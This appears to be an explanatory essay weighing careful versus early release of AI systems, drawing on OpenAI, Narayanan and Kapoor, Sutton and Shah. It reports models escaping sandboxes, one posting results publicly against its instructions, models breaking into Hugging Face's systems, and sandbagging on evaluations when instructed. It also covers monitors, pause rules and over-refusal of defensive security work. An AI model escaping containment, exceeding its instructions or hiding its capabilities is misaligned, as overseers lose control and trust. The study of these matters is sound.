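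A failure rate of 0.3% may be acceptable if people would get 1% of the same tasks wrong, because using the model would then reduce the number of failures. This is a good argument for using it to sort photographs, but a much weaker one for tasks in which a single failure could shut down a hospital's computers, because a low average failure rate is weak evidence about the worst case.

Tests alone can't push p low enough, so developers also have to reduce c, the damage from each failure. They can give an agent access only to the files it needs, keep backups it can't reach, and require a person's approval before it sends money. OpenAI says Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions, and that its monitoring can stop a task partway through. These measures limit the damage from failures no tester has thought of.

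OpenAI acknowledges that its checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. At launch, Astra would not write the small demonstration attacks that security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real, because criminals could use them too. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for defenders within weeks, but until it did, they had to confirm flaws some other way.

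## The case for careful release without extensive safeguards

The case for releasing AI sooner starts from problems like the one Astra's restrictions caused for security teams. Its supporters favour *staged release*, which means giving a system to a few users first and widening access as evidence accumulates, without waiting for extensive safeguards. OpenAI uses the term *iterative deployment* for doing this over a series of models, so that experience with each one improves the next. Supporters make four separate arguments: some failures appear only in use, delay withholds benefits, society can adapt its defences, and central control is itself a danger.

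### Failures that appear only in use

Nobody can calculate how a neural network will behave the way an engineer can for Barto's bridge, so developers have to find out by trying it. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment. On that view, experience with weaker systems would teach it little, so it treated them with outsized caution and at first withheld GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

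OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this with the example of a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its own staff access, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. It had instructions to post the results of one experiment only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at such barriers, so tests written for those models didn't cover this much persistence.

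OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. OpenAI then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that a fixed set of tests isn't enough. But the users were employees whose sessions OpenAI was monitoring, so the case supports a small trial with monitoring and a way to pause, both of which are safeguards. It is also weak evidence of what criminals would do with the model.

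### What a delay costs

Holding back a useful system harms the people it would have helped, even though nobody can name them. Suppose a tool would save hospitals $10 million a month but has a 2% chance of causing a failure that costs $200 million. If another month of testing would halve that chance, the delay would avoid $2 million of expected harm but give up $10 million of savings, so the hospitals should have the tool now. If the failure would cost $5 billion, the same delay would avoid $50 million of expected harm, and the testing would be well worth doing.

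Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can weigh AI's risks against its benefits in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of catastrophic risk aren't based on comparable past events, and that nobody can reliably measure the benefits that restrictions prevent. This is a problem for supporters of early release as well as supporters of restrictions, because showing that the benefits of early release outweigh the risks requires measuring those benefits.

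The argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where a delay can also cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits on Astra came while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before attackers catch up. Every week that a hospital's security team waits for access uses up part of that window. But the window lasts only while attackers don't have the same tools, so the argument supports releasing a system to defenders first, not to everyone.

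### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main protection against misuse should come from outside the model. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal someone's password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the person asking knows how it will be used. If the model refuses every such request, honest businesses can't use it to write marketing emails. Email filters and browser warnings work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

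They call this approach *resilience* and contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If restricting access stops 99% of attacks, three independent defences that each stop 80% do slightly better, because only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attacks get past all three. The restriction stops nothing once somebody leaks the model's weights, whereas if one of the three defences fails completely, the other two still stop 96% of attacks. Real defences often share weaknesses, so the advantage is usually smaller.

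The two returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, pointing out that automated tools anyone could download have for years been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

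Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that such transitions can be painful. In the early days of internet attacks, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and they accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run. They think the benefit would last only a few months, because by then models that anyone can download would have caught up.

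A few months could still matter a great deal to a hospital that needs to replace its old software. Society's ability to adapt is a reason to start building defences now, but it doesn't show that a company should release a system before those defences exist. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires.

### Central control as a danger

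In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). About 20 partners had access until the Commerce Department cleared a broad release in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

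This restriction lasted only a few weeks, but a government that approves customers one by one could favour its friends. Narayanan and Kapoor are most suspicious of government action when it restricts people who haven't caused harm, comes before clear evidence, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

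None of this is an argument against a company testing its own model or an email provider improving its filter. Weak rules don't guarantee decentralisation, because a few companies may still make all the important decisions.

Richard Sutton states the argument more broadly. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he draws a parallel between the politics of AI and the politics of people, and says that both need decentralised cooperation. China Daily's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that in Shanghai in September 2025 he called fear of AI exaggerated and said that some of the groups and individuals who encourage it also gain from it. Some people probably do benefit from the fear, but others benefit from dismissing it, and neither motive is evidence of how dangerous a system is. Cooperation also works best among people who can refuse to deal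 with each other, so it offers less protection to someone whose computer is attacked by an AI agent they have never dealt with.

### Sutton on succession

Sutton also thinks AI will eventually succeed humanity as the most powerful intelligence on Earth. He gave Patel a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation represents a single human point of view that could decide how the world should run.
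2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession by AI or AI-enhanced people is inevitable, and encourages people to welcome it. He argues that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the intelligence they design and be able to improve it. He considers this change one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, and says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them.

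Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured. He said that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand the future to them. He argued that someone in Russia in the 1900s who thought the tsar was doing badly should still have asked what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Sutton replied that humanity's record is far from perfect, and that people should work on their own local goals because attempts to dictate the whole future lead to conflict. But he agreed that we should try to make the future good, and said change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

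That condition is a good argument for safeguards. People can't refuse a change unless they can stop it, and an AI system that nobody can switch off takes that choice away.

The other arguments for early release don't depend on succession. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge forever can still believe that use reveals failures, that delay does harm, and that society can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to stay in control, and they also oppose central control.

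### Shah's alternative to tests and promises

Rohin Shah leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, Shah argued that the safety community puts too much effort into fixed commitments and tests before release. He was speaking for himself, not for Google.

Shah objects to commitments because the best course of action keeps changing. Two or three years earlier, many researchers wanted to add more writing about AI safety to the pretraining data so that models could help with safety research. Most would now rather filter it out, because a model might learn from it how to imitate a malicious AI or evade its safeguards. A company that had promised to add the data would now be committed to a bad policy. It would probably break the promise, and Shah pointed out that Anthropic had weakened the language of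 its own safety policy.

On testing, he said that companies want to launch quickly, so tying tests to a launch encourages them to use fast tests instead of good ones. He prefers regular testing with a safety buffer. If an ability grows by at most g points a month and the company tests every t months, the alarm has to go off at least

$$b = g \times t$$

points below the dangerous level. With growth of 5 points a month and a test every two months, an alarm set 10 points below that level is just enough. If growth speeds up to 15 points a month, a model that was just below the alarm at one test could be 20 points past the danger level by the next.

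The method therefore depends on progress being fairly smooth, as Shah thinks it is. In cybersecurity, OpenAI released its first model with "High" capability in February 2026 and decided in August that Astra might be "Critical", so it had about six months' warning. Other abilities have improved more suddenly. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months with the same harness.

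Shah makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which small changes in training can alter a lot. The large differences in misbehaviour between OpenAI's models support his view. Before every launch, Google DeepMind tests for some kinds of misbehaviour, such as helping someone write a suicide note, and it won't launch a model that does badly enough on these tests.

Shah would rather rely on outside experts who know a company well enough to judge its decisions than on promises. When Wiblin compared this to central banks, whose staff are in constant contact with the banks they supervise, Shah said it was almost exactly the model he wanted. He also likes scorecards that rank companies on safety, because companies might compete to improve their scores.

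A similar arrangement began in November 2026, when OpenAI let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess its alignment work and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, these assessors are there by agreement with OpenAI. Expert advice may not be enough when a launch is at stake. Shah's own team is advisory, and he said Google's chief executive could overrule it.

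### A staged release, step by step

Suppose a company releases an agent that manages people's email and files. Each user gives it ten tasks a day, and each stage lasts ten days. The last two columns show how many serious failures to expect if they occur once in 10,000 tasks or once in 10 million.

| Stage | Users | Tasks | Failures at 1 in 10,000 | Failures at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
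| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 5 million | 500 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 million | 100 million | 10,000 | 10 |

The company monitors every session for deleted files, unauthorised access and unexpected messages, and staff read users' complaints. It pauses the release if it finds a sixth serious failure in stage 1. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 93% chance of being paused. The company then fixes the fault before releasing the agent to a million people. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has less than a 0.1% chance of being paused, so false alarms would be rare.

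A single very serious event needs a faster rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that the company uses during training and testing. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and otherwise they are supposed to pause it. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

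Staged release works in the email example because failures are frequent and easy to notice, and users can restore deleted files from a backup. If the monitoring misses half the failures, the chance of stopping in stage 1 falls from 93% to 38%. If each failure takes 30 days to discover, the company will have finished all three stages before it learns of the first one, and about 10,500 tasks will already have gone wrong.

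Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about visibility by comparing self-driving cars with social media. People can usually tell whether a self-driving car was at fault in a crash, and if it was, the company's reputation suffers immediately. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more careful. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, so the companies that run them have had much less reason to change them. Similarly, an AI companion that gradually made its users lonelier could pass every stage of a release before anyone noticed the harm.

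Rare failures are even harder to catch. An agent that fails once in 10 million tasks has a 99% chance of getting through stage 1 without a failure, and a 60% chance of getting through the first two stages. The first failure comes after an average of 10 million tasks, however slowly the company adds users. Staging only gives the company time to prevent a second failure, which is enough if the first one deletes somebody's inbox, but not if it shuts down a power grid.

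Near misses can reveal a danger before it causes a disaster. If the agent attempts something dangerous 1,000 times for each time it succeeds, stage 1 should produce about ten attempts, and a good monitor could catch them. But some disasters happen without near misses. A pause is also useless once people have downloaded the model's weights, because the company can't take them back.

Light safeguards are enough when harm appears early and often, and somebody can undo it. A writing assistant usually meets these conditions, but an agent that can move a company's money does not unless the bank can reverse its payments. Light safeguards still include monitoring, backups and the ability to stop the system.

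### OpenAI's policy and its practice in 2026

When OpenAI published its policy of iterative deployment in early 2025, Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, objected that it shifted the burden of proof, tipping OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under the policy, OpenAI still tests models before release and may limit a risky one to trusted users. Its *Preparedness Framework* also rules out releasing a model with High capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, though OpenAI's leaders decide what counts as sufficient.

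In 2026, OpenAI was more cautious than Brundage had feared. During an internal test with reduced safeguards, its models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI now monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

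The Hugging Face incident also exposes a gap in the case for staged release. The models harmed another company before OpenAI had released them to anyone, and adding users gradually cannot prevent harm that happens before release.

Fried reported that OpenAI first gave Astra to selected organisations in its Daybreak security programme and promised paying customers access "in the coming days". A stage of a few days is long enough to notice a common fault, but not one that takes a month to appear. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers for longer, which is appropriate because those abilities are riskier.

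Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The next day, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had withdrawn a planned release, probably delaying GPT-6.1. OpenAI still learns from how its models are used, including that it should do more before releasing them.

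### How much of the dispute is about strictness

Very little of this dispute is about whether to have safeguards at all. Shah tests models before launch and wants outside auditors. Narayanan and Kapoor support safety regulation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, they oppose only safety laws they consider overly aggressive. Sutton comes closest to rejecting safeguards, but he objects to central control, which a company doesn't need in order to test its own software. Barto has not asked companies to wait for proof of perfect safety.

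Most of the disagreement is about how strict the safeguards should be, who should decide, and what to do when the evidence is incomplete. After 100,000 tasks without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 33,000. A company that stops only if it sees evidence of danger would move to the next stage, while one that needs evidence of safety to continue might wait. Both would probably continue with a writing assistant, but they could disagree about an agent with access to a power grid.

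The deepest disagreement is about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it real power. Byrnes worries about a system that behaves well until it has that power. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, which developers can work on before and after release. OpenAI's tests of Astra give some reason for doubt. When researchers told the model to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it could do so undetected. This shows that good behaviour early in a release may be weak evidence about behaviour later, although Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it would deceive anyone on its own initiative.
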